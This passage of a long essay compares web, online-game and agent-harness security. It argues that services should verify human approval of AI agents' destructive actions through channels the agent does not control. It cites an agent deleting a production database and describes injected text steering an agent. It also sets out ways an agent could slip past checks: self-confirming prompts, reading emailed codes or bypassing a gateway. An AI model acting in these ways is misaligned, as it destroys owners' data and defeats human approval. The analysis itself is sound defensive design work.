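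NoTamper's standard also fits forms better than it fits agents. Bisht and colleagues expect a server to be at least as strict as its client because the server often has more information, such as which usernames are taken. But a harness often has information about the task that the service lacks. It may rightly refuse to delete a database because nobody asked for the deletion, even though the service should accept the same request when the owner does ask. If applied to an agent, NoTamper's comparison would flag every deletion that the harness refuses but the token allows as a suspected flaw in the service.

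### Rules that servers leave to the browser

Web servers also rely on the client deliberately in some cases, the most important being the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so a mail site and a news site have different origins. Under the policy, a script from one origin normally cannot read pages from another.

Suppose a user is logged in to a mail service and opens a malicious site in a second tab. A script on that site can make the browser request the inbox, and the browser may attach the user's login cookie, which identifies the user to the mail service. The service may then return the inbox to the browser, but the browser does not let the script read it. The mail service cannot enforce this restriction, because it does not control what happens to the inbox inside the browser.

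A user can disable the same-origin policy in their own browser, and some browsers have a developer setting for this. Doing so exposes the user's own mail to every site they visit and gives them no access to anyone else's. The policy protects the same person who can disable it, so the assumption of a hostile client behind "never trust the client" does not hold here.

Content Security Policy works in a similar way, except that each site writes its own rules. The server sends a header along with the page, for example:

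```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'
```

A browser that receives this header runs only script files from the site's own origin. If an attacker plants a script in a comment on the page, the browser does not run it. The server should still remove scripts from comments before publishing them. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the standard, recommends the policy as an additional layer of defence, not the first.

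People rely on these rules enough to treat a gap in them as a security flaw in the browser. For example, CIRCL's database lists a Google Chrome flaw under CWE-602. In versions before a June 2026 update, an attacker who persuaded a user to install a malicious extension could bypass Content Security Policy. The entry fits the category poorly because no server was missing a check, and the flaw was fixed in the client.

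### A valid request that the user never intended

The same-origin policy stops a malicious site from reading another site's pages, but it does not generally stop the malicious site from sending requests. Cross-site request forgery exploits this gap, since the attacker does not need to read the reply. A user logs in to a bank and then visits the attacker's page, where a script submits an invisible form to the bank with the attacker's account and an amount already filled in. If the browser attaches the bank's login cookie, the bank receives a well-formed request from an authenticated customer who is allowed to transfer the money.

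The bank needs evidence that the request came from its own page. Repeating the form's checks on the server would not provide it, because all the values are valid. The usual solution is an anti-forgery token, a random value that the bank puts in a hidden field of its transfer form. The bank refuses any transfer without the correct value. Unlike the access tokens that agents use, an anti-forgery token grants no rights by itself.

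The attacker's page cannot supply the value because the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the bank's form. The user can read the field, but this is harmless because the value only has to stay hidden from other sites. Hidden fields failed the early shops because the shops needed protection from the user. The bank's server must check the value, or it would accept the forged form. The browser must also enforce the same-origin policy, because otherwise a script could fetch the genuine form, copy the value and send a request that the bank could not distinguish from a real one.

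Browsers provide two further aids. A server can set the SameSite attribute on its login cookie, and the browser then leaves the cookie out of most or all requests that other sites start, depending on the setting. Browsers also report the origin of many requests in a header, much like the referrer that the shopping carts checked. A shopper could forge that header, but a script running in someone else's browser cannot set it to a false origin, so it is much better evidence against a malicious website. The server must still refuse requests where the header is missing, which the carts did not do.

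A valid anti-forgery token doesn't prove that the user intended the request. In clickjacking, the attacker loads the bank's real page invisibly over a harmless-looking one, so the user clicks the transfer button without seeing it and the request carries a valid token. The bank can use Content Security Policy to forbid other sites from embedding its pages, but this defense also relies on the browser to enforce it.

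### Whom a check protects

Where a check can sit depends on whom it protects and from whom:

| Check | Whom it protects | From whom or what | Can the client enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price in an order is correct | The shop | The shopper | No, the shopper controls the browser |
| The account to debit belongs to the customer | Other customers | The logged-in customer | No, for the same reason |
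| A script cannot read another site's pages | The user | Other websites | Yes, and the server cannot do it alone |
| A transfer request comes from the bank's own page | The user | Other websites | In part; the server checks a value that the browser keeps secret |
| An agent does not delete its owner's database unasked | The owner | The model's mistakes and injected text | Yes, if the agent cannot alter or bypass the harness |

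The bank and Landshop flaws that the NoTamper team found belong with the second row, where no harness check can replace a server check. The last row is more like the browser's rules, because the owner of the harness has no reason to remove the safeguard.

Whether a check in the harness is sufficient can depend on who controls the harness. Suppose a company installs a coding agent on an employee's laptop and sets the harness to block changes to the production database. The block protects both the company and the employee from the model's mistakes. It is as weak as a hidden price field against a dishonest employee, who can take the agent's access token and send the request with another program. To prevent this, the company needs to use a token that does not grant access to the production database.

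The comparison with browsers also has limits. A browser tracks the origin of each script and can apply different rules to each, whereas a language model reads the user's task, the bank's page and the attacker's email as one body of text. If injected text causes an agent to make a transfer through a browser, the agent opens the bank's genuine form and submits it with a valid anti-forgery token. The request comes from the right origin, so the web's defences against forged requests do not stop it.

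Services can also rely on harnesses much less than on browsers. Every major browser implements the same-origin policy, which public standards describe in detail. Harnesses share no comparable rule, and an ordinary request to a database service doesn't show whether the harness prompted anyone for approval.

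## What online games learned about checking players' software

Operators of online games have dealt with this uncertainty since the 1980s. Their servers receive requests from programs on players' computers, and some players alter those programs to gain an advantage. Game companies moved decisions to the server, and later also installed software on players' machines to look for tampering. Their experience shows how well such checks work when the client's owner is trying to defeat them.

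### How game developers arrived at the rule

Lucasfilm Games began developing Habitat, one of the first commercial virtual worlds for large numbers of people, in 1985. Each player's home computer drew the scene and turned joystick movements into requests. A central system, the backend, held the state of the world and enforced its rules. In *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, Morningstar and Farmer (1990) give the designers' "prime directive": "The backend shall not assume the validity of anything a player computer tells it."

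The directive limited what kind of game the designers could build. They left out combat that depended on joystick skill, because an altered program could report a hit whether or not the player had hit anything. Altering the program required studying about 100 kilobytes of dense machine code, but some players did it. The designers also broke the rule for a few features where doing so saved a lot of work and they thought cheating would do no real harm, and players cheated in exactly those features.

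Morningstar and Farmer had no such worries about single-player games, where someone who cheats by altering the game harms nobody else.

A server's checks can become outdated when developers change the rules they enforce. *Security in Online Games* (Kirmse, 1997) describes a case from Meridian 59, an early graphical internet game in which new players assigned numerical values to their character's attributes. The developers changed the selection method but forgot to update the matching check on the server. Someone soon altered the client to send enormous values and shared it with friends. The first fix compared the sum of the values with a limit. Within a week, a player had found values whose sum exceeded the largest number the server could store, so it wrapped around to a small, legal number. Bisht and colleagues later found the same original mistake in web forms, where developers keep two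 copies of a rule and update only one.

Pritchard (2000), in *How to Hurt the Hackers*, draws on Age of Empires, a strategy game whose organisers had to cancel tournaments because of cheating. He calls a client "authoritative" if other players' machines accept its reports as facts, for example that an opponent has lost 200 points to a spell. For games without a central server, he recommends replacing commands with command *requests*. Every player's machine runs a full copy of the game, checks each request against that copy and rejects illegal moves. A cheater can then corrupt only their own copy, and the machines regularly compare checksums to find the copy that differs. The rule can therefore work without a server, as long as the check runs on a machine the cheater does not control. But every machine holds the whole state of the game, so an altered client can show its player the hidden parts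 of the map.

The best-known version of the rule in games is "The client is in the hands of the enemy." People often credit it to the game designer Raph Koster, but in *How to hack an MMO* he denies having said it first. He thinks this wording may come from Kelton Flinn and that many developers arrived at the idea independently. Habitat's directive has the same meaning but quite different wording, which is consistent with independent discovery. Koster also explains that developers keep breaking the rule because a client that already holds most of the world's data loads faster and uses much less bandwidth, so "we want to trust the client".

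In the interview *Exploiting Online Games* (McGraw and Farrow, 2007), the security consultant Gary McGraw describes the problem in terms of trust boundaries, which depend on who controls which information. World of Warcraft, which had over nine million players, let the client control each character's position, so players could move across the world by changing a value in their own computer's memory. McGraw sees no need for a completely trustworthy client and would rather have the server trust incoming data much less. He expected the same mistake to appear in other software that runs largely on users' machines.

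### One movement request

Server authority is a design in which the server alone determines the state of the world and the client only sends requests. Suppose a character can run at 5 metres per second. The server last accepted the character's position 0.2 seconds ago, at (10, 4) on a map measured in metres. The client now sends a request to move the character to (10.8, 4).

1. The server takes the starting position from its own records and ignores any starting position in the message.
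2. It compares the distance with the character's top speed. The character could have covered 5 × 0.2 = 1 metre, and the request is for 0.8 metres.
3. It looks on its own map for a wall or another obstacle between the two points.
4. If there is none, it records the new position and informs the clients of nearby players. Otherwise, it keeps the old position and tells the client to move the character back.

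The server accepts the move only if

distance(old, new) ≤ top speed × elapsed time

and the path is clear. A request to move to (40, 4) fails the speed check. If there is a wall at 10.5, the request for (10.8, 4) passes the speed check but fails the obstacle check.

To avoid a visible delay, the client usually shows the movement before the server replies. If the server refuses the move, the character jumps back to its old position. An altered client can ignore the refusal and draw the character on the far side of the wall, but the server still records it on the near side, and the other players still see it there.

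Thorough checks take computing time, and movement messages arrive constantly. Kirmse suggests comparing distances to catch the worst cheating, and checking every move for collisions if the server has enough capacity. Otherwise, it can check a random sample of moves, even later on another machine. Koster notes that servers often rely on simple speed limits, so a short step through a wall may succeed.

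A game can tolerate a few illegal steps, but a service that checked only a sample of deletions could lose a database to one it didn't check. The service also has much less reason to sample, because an agent does not normally delete databases many times a second, and an extra half-second for a full check rarely matters.

Server authority also covers what data the server sends. Early in EverQuest's history, the server sent each client data on every monster in the area, and altered clients showed all of the monsters on a map. Koster advises assuming that the player can see anything the client receives. A service used by AI agents should likewise limit what an agent can read as well as what it can change.

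### Could the approved client have sent this message?

Under server authority, programmers have to write each check by hand, and clients have to send detailed information about what players do, which uses bandwidth, one of the largest costs for operators of big games. *Server-side Verification of Client Behavior in Online Games* (Bethea, Cochran and Reiter, 2010) proposes a way to leave more of the game to the client and still detect altered clients. Its verifier derives the checks from the approved client's code. It checks whether any sequence of user inputs to that client could have produced the messages the server received.

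They explain the method with a tiny game. In each round, the client reads a key and sends the server the player's location, but not the key. The up arrow adds 1 to the location, the down arrow subtracts 1, Escape ends the game, and any other key leaves the location unchanged.

The verifier uses symbolic execution, which means that it runs the client's code with a placeholder instead of an actual key and follows every branch. Each branch that sends a message gives a condition on the new location:

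- new = old + 1
- new = old − 1
- new = old

If a client reports 8 and then 9, the first condition holds, so an honest player could have pressed the up arrow. If it next reports 12, none of the conditions holds, so the client cannot be the approved one. In larger games, a message may have several possible explanations. The verifier keeps all of them until later messages rule some out, so it can also detect a message that would be legal in another game but is impossible after this player's earlier moves.

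Bethea and colleagues tested the method on two games. XPilot is an open-source spaceship game with roughly 150,000 lines of code, and its server already controlled almost everything. They wrote the other game, Cap-Man, which resembles Pac-Man and has about 1,000 lines. They deliberately broke the rule in it by letting the client control the player's position, power-ups and bombs without any checks by the server. The client reports a bomb only when it explodes, 3 to 15 rounds after the player sets it, so the verifier has to consider every place and time the player might have set it. The verifier also inferred from the client's code that a player can have only one bomb at a time.

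In Cap-Man, the method detected impossible jumps, unearned power-ups and invented explosions. Anything the approved client could have sent passes the check, so the method raises no false alarms if the symbolic execution covers every path through the client. However, the checks were slow. The table shows averages for recordings of 2,000 rounds, and the last column multiplies them by the number of rounds.

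| Game and method | Length of play | Average check per round | Check of the whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPilot, general method | About 1 minute | 8.6 seconds | Nearly 5 hours |
| XPilot, with a shortcut specific to the game | About 1 minute | About 0.75 seconds | About 25 minutes |
| Cap-Man, conditions derived during the check | 6 to 7 minutes | 0.75 seconds | About 25 minutes |
| Cap-Man, conditions derived in advance | 6 to 7 minutes | 0.31 seconds | About 10 minutes |

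The operator would therefore have to record games and check them later, perhaps only those of suspects or winners.

Cochran and Reiter's 2013 follow-up, *Toward Online Verification of Client Behavior in Distributed Applications*, sped up the search by training the verifier on recordings of honest play. The verifier first tried the paths through the code that most resembled those recordings. This let Cochran and Reiter remove an artificial limit on the number of inputs per round. The 2010 search might never have ended without that limit. Checking an XPilot message now took less than 0.1 seconds on average. But the game sent 32 messages a second, so the verifier still fell behind, and it needed another eight minutes after play had ended to finish checking one recording of about 70 seconds.

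The verifier did better with TetriNET, a multiplayer version of Tetris that sends a message only about every 1.6 seconds. Some messages took more than 10 seconds to check, but in the fastest configuration the verifier had typically caught up by the end of the game. In that configuration, each client message includes a hint of up to two bytes about the path the client took through its code, which made these messages 17% larger on average. The server does not have to trust the hint, since a false one would hardly affect the work needed to expose an altered client. Cochran and Reiter simulated the hints rather than building them into the client.

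The gain applies only to honest clients, because proving that *no* input could have produced a message takes about as long as before. Cochran and Reiter suggest that when a server cannot verify a client quickly, it should offer provisional service, either with fewer privileges or with a log that lets it undo the client's actions. A service could similarly delay an agent's deletions until it has more evidence.

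The method would not reveal whether a harness had asked for approval. Suppose the approved harness deletes a database only after a person clicks "approve". The click, like the key in the tiny game, is a user input that the service does not receive. When a deletion request arrives, the verifier checks whether any input could explain it, and a click on "approve" always could. A request from an altered harness that never showed the prompt would therefore also pass. The verifier could catch only requests that the approved harness would never send, whatever the person clicked.

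### Legal moves that no person made

Bethea and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in games, where a player could escape detection by writing a new client from scratch, as long as it sends only messages that the approved client could have sent. Many bots, programs that play in a person's place, use the approved client itself. An aiming aid turns the character towards an opponent at the moment of the shot. An exceptionally skilled person could have made the same move, so checking that the move is legal does not show whether a person or a program made it.

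Players can also exploit legal moves without any extra software. In Habitat, one vending machine accidentally sold crystal balls for 18,000 tokens while machines elsewhere in town bought them for 30,000, and a few players noticed. The backend processed each sale correctly at the prices it held, so checking individual requests would not have revealed the mistake.

Operators look for patterns over many moves to find bots and aiming aids. Pritchard describes an early server program for the shooter Quake that banned players whose aim was statistically too good. This was controversial because some people really are that good. The makers of aiming aids responded by making the aim slightly less perfect. McGraw reports that companies sometimes ban excellent players by mistake.

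Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100,000 players cheat, and a detector flags 90% of the cheaters and 1% of the honest players. It flags 900 cheaters and 990 honest players, so more than half of the players it flags are innocent. The operator can raise the threshold to protect honest players, but then more cheaters escape.

The server is a good place for this kind of detection. Cheaters can falsify what happens on their own machines, but they have to outperform other players to win, and *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) points out that the server records every action that affects the game. It is less certain how well the detectors work in practice. According to *XGuardian* (2026), researchers had tested most earlier server-side and client-side methods only on small simulated datasets. A more recent server-side method used a large set of real games,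 but its accuracy was relatively low.

Game companies describe similar difficulties. Embark, the studio behind the shooter Arc Raiders, uses machine learning to find suspicious patterns in gameplay data, according to GamesRadar+'s *It's an ongoing fight, and we're committed*. In PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders promises severe repercussions for cheating*, the studio says behavioural methods take longer to develop and don't always offer the instant certainty of detecting a cheat program. It therefore bans players permanently when the detection is strong, and otherwise suspends them temporarily and gives them one chance to improve. NetEase, the publisher of Marvel Rivals, combines behavioural detection with manual checks and software on players' machines. After an update in May 2026, it banned 485 accounts within four days, according to VGC's *Marvel Rivals executes 'immediate, targeted purge' after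 cheating spikes following weekend update* (2026).

A database service could similarly watch for an agent that suddenly deletes hundreds of records. But an aiming aid is detected from a pattern over many shots, and an agent can destroy a production database with a single ordinary-looking request, before any pattern appears.

### Anti-cheat software on players' machines

Blizzard, the company behind World of Warcraft, also ran a program called Warden on players' computers that looked for known cheat programs and could report them to the company. Koster objects that Warden, too, runs on a computer the cheater controls, so the server has to guard against the same threats anyway. McGraw agrees that a cheater who can alter the game's memory can alter Warden just as easily, and he would prefer that companies stop spying on players. He still says Warden works, because players told him how quickly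 it detected one cheat program and banned its users.

Many newer anti-cheat systems run in the kernel, the part of the operating system with the most extensive rights, where ordinary programs cannot easily interfere with them. This also makes them more intrusive, so *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) compares defences by their effects on privacy and performance as well as by how well they detect cheating. It also covers protected hardware, which is related to attestation (cryptographic evidence about which software a client is running).

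The benefit of anti-cheat software is hard to measure because successful cheaters stay hidden. In 2024, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues at the University of Birmingham and the University of Warwick studied the market for cheats instead. In *Anti-Cheat*, they examined 80 websites that sell cheats, some for hundreds of dollars a month, and estimated the sites' combined revenue at between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year.

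The Birmingham team also compared cheat prices with the strength of each game's defences. Cheats cost more for games with stronger protection, according to The Debrief's *Cheat in online games*, which reports that Counter-Strike 2 and Battlefield 1 had the weakest protection and Valorant and Fortnite the strongest. A later talk by the team, *Watching the Watchers*, adds that strong defences affect how long cheats are out of service.

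This is the best evidence in games that a client-side check can be useful without being secure. Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, says no game has an unbreakable anti-cheat, but the stronger systems appear to make cheating more expensive. However, prices also depend on how many people want to cheat in a particular game and what they can pay, and a high price does not show how many players gave up on cheating.

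Publishers' own figures are larger but harder to interpret. Electronic Arts (EA) uses a kernel-level system called Javelin in Battlefield 6 and publishes a "match infection rate", the percentage of matches with at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6's Javelin anti-cheat stopped over 580,000 cheating attempts* reports that in December 2025 the rate varied between about 2.0% and 3.1%, and Javelin blocked 580,389 attempts to cheat or tamper with the game. For January 2026, PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* reports 384,918 blocked attempts and a rise in the infection rate from 2.28% to 3.09%. PC Gamer attributes the rise to better detection, which can increase the rate even if cheating doesn't, because the rate includes suspected cheaters.

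The number of blocked attempts does not show how many people made them or how many other attempts succeeded. For example, the Javelin anti-cheat system blocked 265,550 attempts in its first week in Apex Legends, according to Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anticheat Stopped 265,550 Cheat Attempts in Its First Week*. In November 2026, Kicevski reported in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* that Javelin was banning 51% more cheaters than the previous system. That could reflect better detection, more cheating or both. A total number of bans, such as the 263,000 in 2026 in GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty*, does not distinguish between these explanations either.

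A more informative figure from EA is that in January, 212 of the 224 cheat programs, sellers and communities it was tracking reported problems such as failed features, detection or downtime. Sellers have little reason to exaggerate their own failures. But the count does not separate brief interruptions from cheats that disappeared for good, and EA selected and counted the cases itself.

A harness's log of refused tool calls has the same gap, since it does not show how many of those calls were unwanted or how many unwanted calls got through.

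### What carries over to agents

The lesson from games applies almost unchanged to a service with many customers, because a database provider has no more control over its customers' harnesses than a game company has over players' computers. Habitat also suggests that the provider should be wary of exceptions that seem harmless.

Legality checks are also limited in agent harnesses, because a permitted deletion may be unintended, just as a legal move in a game may come from a bot.

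But we can infer much less from the weakness of anti-cheat software about whether a harness can protect its own owner. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* contrasts anti-cheat with antivirus software. The user of an antivirus program wants it to work, while a cheating player helps the attack succeed. Players can also study the game on their own machines for as long as they like and buy tools from specialists. A harness's owner, like the antivirus user, normally wants the protection to work.

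The closest parallel to a mistaken agent in these accounts is an administrator who made careless changes to the game world during Meridian 59's beta test while still learning the system. Hours later, characters' names began to disappear, and monsters turned up in players' inventories and attacked them. The administrator wasn't cheating and had the right to make the changes, so a check for altered clients would have found nothing wrong. The developers restored the game from a backup several hours old, and Kirmse afterwards advised giving out administrative powers as sparingly as possible.

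## How a service can confirm what a person approved

Meridian 59's developers repaired the careless administrator's changes from a backup, without knowing what the administrator had meant to do. A service can likewise limit the damage from unwanted deletions in several ways without knowing what the owner intended. It can also ask the owner, over a channel the agent does not control. Banks and the organisations that write login standards have worked out much of how to do this, mostly before agents existed.

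### Limiting damage without knowing the intent

The simplest measure is a narrow token without the right to delete. For agents whose work requires deleting data, a service can offer delayed deletion, also called soft delete. It hides the database from ordinary requests at once but erases the data only after a waiting period, during which the owner can cancel. Railway adopted this after the PocketOS deletion. In the earlier worked example, *u*, the share of deletions that the service can undo, then becomes the share that the owner notices in time. If owners notice 60% of unwanted deletions within a day and 95% within a week, extending the wait from a day to a week reduces the number of databases lost per 100 unwanted deletions from 40 to 5.

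Programs that use the database stop working as soon as the service hides it, so the wait does not prevent an outage. A company that must remove a leaked password or a customer's personal data may not be able to wait a week. A service can add an immediate purge for such cases, but an agent that can call the purge can bypass the delay. The service also needs to guard against overwriting, since an agent can destroy a record by replacing its contents.

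A mail service can make sending reversible in the same way, by holding each outgoing message for ten minutes. This raises *u* for email above zero, but only for mistakes that somebody notices in that time.

A service can stage a change by preparing it in response to one request and carrying it out only after another. Suppose an agent asks to delete all customers who have been inactive since 2020. The service returns a plan with an ID number and a list of the 41,300 records to be deleted. It deletes nothing until a second request cites that ID. If the records have changed in the meantime, the service should refuse the request and draw up a new plan. The agent can send both requests itself, so the second request doesn't show that a person approved the deletion. However, the plan does turn a vague instruction into a definite list that the harness can check and a person can read.

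A rate limit caps how much an agent can destroy before somebody intervenes. If a token can delete at most *L* records an hour and the owner notices the problem after *t* hours, the agent has destroyed at most *L* × *t* records. With a limit of 100 an hour and a delay of three hours, that is at most 300 records. The service has to count records rather than requests, because one request can delete a whole database.

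Amazon S3, the storage service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, can make ordinary deletions reversible and require a separate credential for permanent ones. With versioning switched on, S3 keeps older versions of each stored object, even after an ordinary delete request. An optional feature, MFA Delete, protects these versions. According to AWS's *Configuring MFA delete*, a request to erase a version permanently must contain the usual credentials plus the serial number and current six-digit code of an authentication device. S3 requires the same code for changing the versioning setting, so an agent cannot just turn the protection off first. The device belongs to the root user, who owns the account, and S3 rejects a permanent deletion request without the code, according to AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*.

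An agent without the device cannot make the final deletion, but the code is not tied to any particular object. If the owner types it into the agent's window to approve one deletion, the agent could use it to request a different one. AWS also accepts virtual devices, which are programs that generate codes. Running such a program on the agent's own machine does little to keep the codes from the agent. Owners also cannot combine the feature with S3's lifecycle rules, which automate the handling of stored objects.

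### Why an answer from the client proves little

Some services respond to a delete request with "Are you sure?" and go ahead if the next request contains `confirm=true`. On a website, a person usually reads the question. When the client is an agent, the question comes back as the result of a tool call, and the model can answer it. The model often has reason to say yes because it is trying to finish the task. The service cannot tell whether the person or the model confirmed. Asking the client to type the name of the database being deleted is no better, because the agent already knows the name.

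The question can still help, because the model may notice the word "production" in it and stop, or a well-built harness may recognise it and show it to a person. But both checks happen on the client's side, and the service gets no evidence that they took place.

Records of earlier approvals have the same weakness if the client supplies them. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, describes a common design for chat programs in which the browser sends the whole conversation to the application's server at every turn. The server uses these messages to rebuild the state of the task, including any approvals. An altered browser program can therefore insert an approval for a refund that no person saw. Checking that the refund is well formed doesn't help, because the invented approval can be well formed too.

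In Vercel's remedy, the server signs each approval request when it issues it. The signature covers the tool's name and the call's number and arguments, so the server can detect any later change to them. Signing is optional, and every machine that might handle the next turn needs the same secret key. The signature proves that the server issued the request, but not that a person approved it, because the "yes" still comes from the client. An altered client could return a genuine request with a "yes" that nobody clicked.

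In Vercel's example, the server is part of the harness and the client is the user's browser. A database service is one step further from the browser and has even less reason to accept a history that a harness sends it. It needs to keep its own record of each approval request it made, who received it and how they answered.

### One deletion with separate confirmation

Separate confirmation means that the service collects the approval itself, over a channel that the requesting client does not control. Suppose an agent asks to delete a database with the internal number db-71. A service could handle the request like this:

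1. It checks that the agent's token allows deletion requests for db-71. Instead of deleting the database, it stores a pending request with its own number, the operation, the object, the object's current version and an expiry time. It tells the harness that the request is waiting.
2. It looks up what the deletion would do and sends the result to the phone that the owner registered earlier: "Delete *customers-production*, 2.1 million records, last used 4 minutes ago. You cannot undo this."
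3. The owner approves with a fingerprint. The phone then signs the details with a key that never leaves it:

   approval = Sign(phone key, request number, operation, object, version, expiry)

4. The service verifies the signature and compares every detail with the pending request. If the database has changed in a way that makes the description wrong, the service discards the approval and asks again.
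5. It marks the approval as used and deletes the database. If the harness repeats the request, the service does not delete anything a second time.

If the agent substitutes another database in step 1, it creates a new pending request, and an approval for the old request does not match it. If the agent has confused two names, the wrong name appears on the owner's phone. This answers the earlier argument from identical requests, because the service also uses the owner's answer to decide and can therefore allow one deletion and refuse another that looked the same.

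The service has to write the wording in step 2 from its own data. If the harness wrote it, injected text could lead the agent to describe the production database as an old test copy. The agent also must not have access to the confirmation channel. It can approve its own requests if it can read emailed codes in the owner's inbox or if it has a token that can register a new phone.

European payment law already requires most of this for bank transfers and card payments, under the name dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a European Union regulation, requires payment companies to show the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. Companies must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process. S3's six-digit code would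 not meet these requirements.

Two of the regulation's special cases are useful for agents. For some card payments, the payer agrees to have a certain amount blocked, and the code is specific to that amount. Similarly, an owner could approve deleting up to 500 records before the agent knows the exact number. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. Taken alone, that clause would allow the amounts to be swapped. If the payer approved €100 for A and €900 for B, paying €900 to A and €100 to B would leave the total and the payees unchanged. The general duty to protect the amounts from tampering should prevent this. A service that deletes in batches should bind the approval to the full list of objects instead of their number, to avoid a similar problem.

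### What OAuth and OpenID supply

Few services would want to invent the whole procedure, and existing standards cover separate parts of it. OAuth is the most common family of standards for issuing tokens, and OpenID Connect is a login standard built on it. In both, an authorization server, which may belong to the service or to another company, authenticates the user, asks for consent and issues tokens.

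Step-up authentication lets a service reject an existing token as insufficient for a particular request. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives the example of a shop that wants a stronger login for purchases above a threshold. The shop refuses the request with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and states which login methods it accepts or how recent the login must be. The client sends the user to the authorization server, obtains a new token and repeats the request. The new token records how and when the user logged in.

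Step-up authentication does not record what the user wanted to do. In Bertocci and Campbell's sample, the user logs in two seconds before the server issues a token that is valid for 2,800 seconds and has the general scope "purchase". An agent could obtain such a token for one purchase and use it for another, as long as the shop still accepts the login as recent enough. A database service that relied on step-up alone could confirm that the owner had logged in recently, but not which database the owner meant.

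Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, fill that gap. They add a field called `authorization_details` in which a client describes exactly what it wants to do, such as paying €123.50 to Merchant A. For a deletion, it might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "database_deletion",
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "locations": ["https://db.example.com"],
  "identifier": "db-71"
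}
```

The authorization server shows these details to the user and stores them with the consent. It also makes them available to the service, which can then refuse to delete anything except db-71. The authorization server can add information that the client did not provide, such as the accounts the user selects on the consent screen, so the user doesn't have to rely only on the agent's description.

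Details can still be too broad. If one entry lists two actions and two kinds of data, the client gets all four combinations. A client that should read contacts and write photos needs two entries, because a single entry would also let it write contacts. No general method exists for deciding whether one set of details permits more than another, so each service has to define its own types and rules. Since the details may travel through the user's browser, Lodderstedt and colleagues require clients to protect them if tampering is a concern. The sample token is valid for an hour, so the service itself has to record that it has already carried out the deletion.

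A client also has to find out which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an error message that a service can use to state what is missing. The proposal was still an IETF draft in June.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually shortened to CIBA, covers the remaining part, the second device. The client names the user to an authorization server, the server contacts the user's phone, and the client receives a token if the user consents. The specification's examples include a bank teller who needs to identify a customer and a shopper who approves a payment at a till with a smartphone.

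Auth0's *Securing AI Agents*, a blog post from a company that sells login services, applies CIBA to an agent that buys things. The sample code sends the question "Do you want to buy" to the user's phone with the quantity and product, but leaves out the price limit mentioned in the sample order. The agent then requests a token with the scope `product:buy`, which doesn't specify a product or quantity. If the code works as written and the user approves one printer cartridge, the shop receives a token whose scope would also cover an order for fifty laptops.

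CIBA allows this mismatch. The client writes the message, which is mainly meant to help the user see that the phone and the other device are dealing with the same transaction, so a short random code is enough. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity network, requires a readable statement of purpose in its version of CIBA, but that statement can still be false. The better solution is to combine the specifications, which Lodderstedt and colleagues expressly allow. The client sends `authorization_details` through CIBA, the server writes the question from them, and the token contains the same details.

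A client could also annoy or attack a user by sending prompts to their phone until they approve one. CIBA has an optional secret code that the user must enter before the server sends a prompt. The code helps only while the user keeps it from the agent. If the harness stores the code for convenience, the agent can send any number of prompts.

### Signed mandates for purchases

With CIBA, the service relies on the authorization server to report that the user consented. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead gives the parties to a purchase signed statements, called mandates, that they can verify themselves. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, distinguishes a checkout mandate, which covers what the user wants to buy, from a payment mandate, which covers how the user wants to pay.

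AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a purchase with the user present. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then asks the user to approve the mandates on a "Trusted Surface", a screen outside the agent's control. A cryptographic hash ties the signed checkout mandate to the merchant's checkout, so the mandate is not valid for any other cart. This link is close to dynamic linking, and the merchant can check it without asking a bank.

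If the user will not be present for a purchase, they sign conditions in advance, such as a budget and permitted payment methods. The agent can then buy anything that meets those conditions without asking again. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* gives the example of an agent buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The merchant learns that a person set the limits and that the purchase stays within them. The signatures are still valid if the agent picks the wrong evening, as long as the conditions do not mention a date.

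The agent also writes the mandates after working out what the user wants, and the AP2 specification does not specify how it does so. If the agent misunderstands the task, the text the user signs will contain the mistake, and only careful reading will catch it. The merchant also depends on the screen. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which builds AP2 into a protocol for online shopping, a platform can act as a "trusted platform provider" with its own signing keys. A merchant that accepts such a platform presumably has to trust that it asked the user properly.

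Kaushik expects the signed records to help settle disputes about what a user authorized. A companion framework from Mastercard and Google, Verifiable Intent, lets banks and merchants check that evidence without relying on each other's logs. This helps a customer get money back after a bad purchase, but it can't restore a deleted database.

AP2 is also at an early stage. Google has given it to FIDO, whose payments group was going to review and develop it further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). In July 2026, the software vendor Lumar's page *AP2* rated adoption as "early pilots", though this is only the vendor's judgement. Several protocols compete with AP2, and PYMNTS expects none to win outright in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). Even less exists for actions other than purchases. *Principal Agent Protocol*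 (2026), a draft filed with the IETF in June, proposes signed mandates for transactions between agents in general, but it is not a standard.

### Marked agent traffic and attestation

A service that can tell an agent sent a request may not need to know what a person approved. A cloud provider that runs a gateway for agents can mark every request that passes through it. Its customers can then write a permission rule that refuses marked deletion requests but still lets the employee using the agent delete things by hand. AWS offers such rules for requests that come through its own managed servers for agent tools.

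Such a rule fails if the agent can bypass the gateway, for instance through a shell with the employee's ordinary credentials. The company can fix this by giving the agent its own credentials, without permission to delete, which makes the mark less important. FIDO has a working group on the broader problem of separating a user's actions from an agent's. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it, according to the FIDO Alliance.

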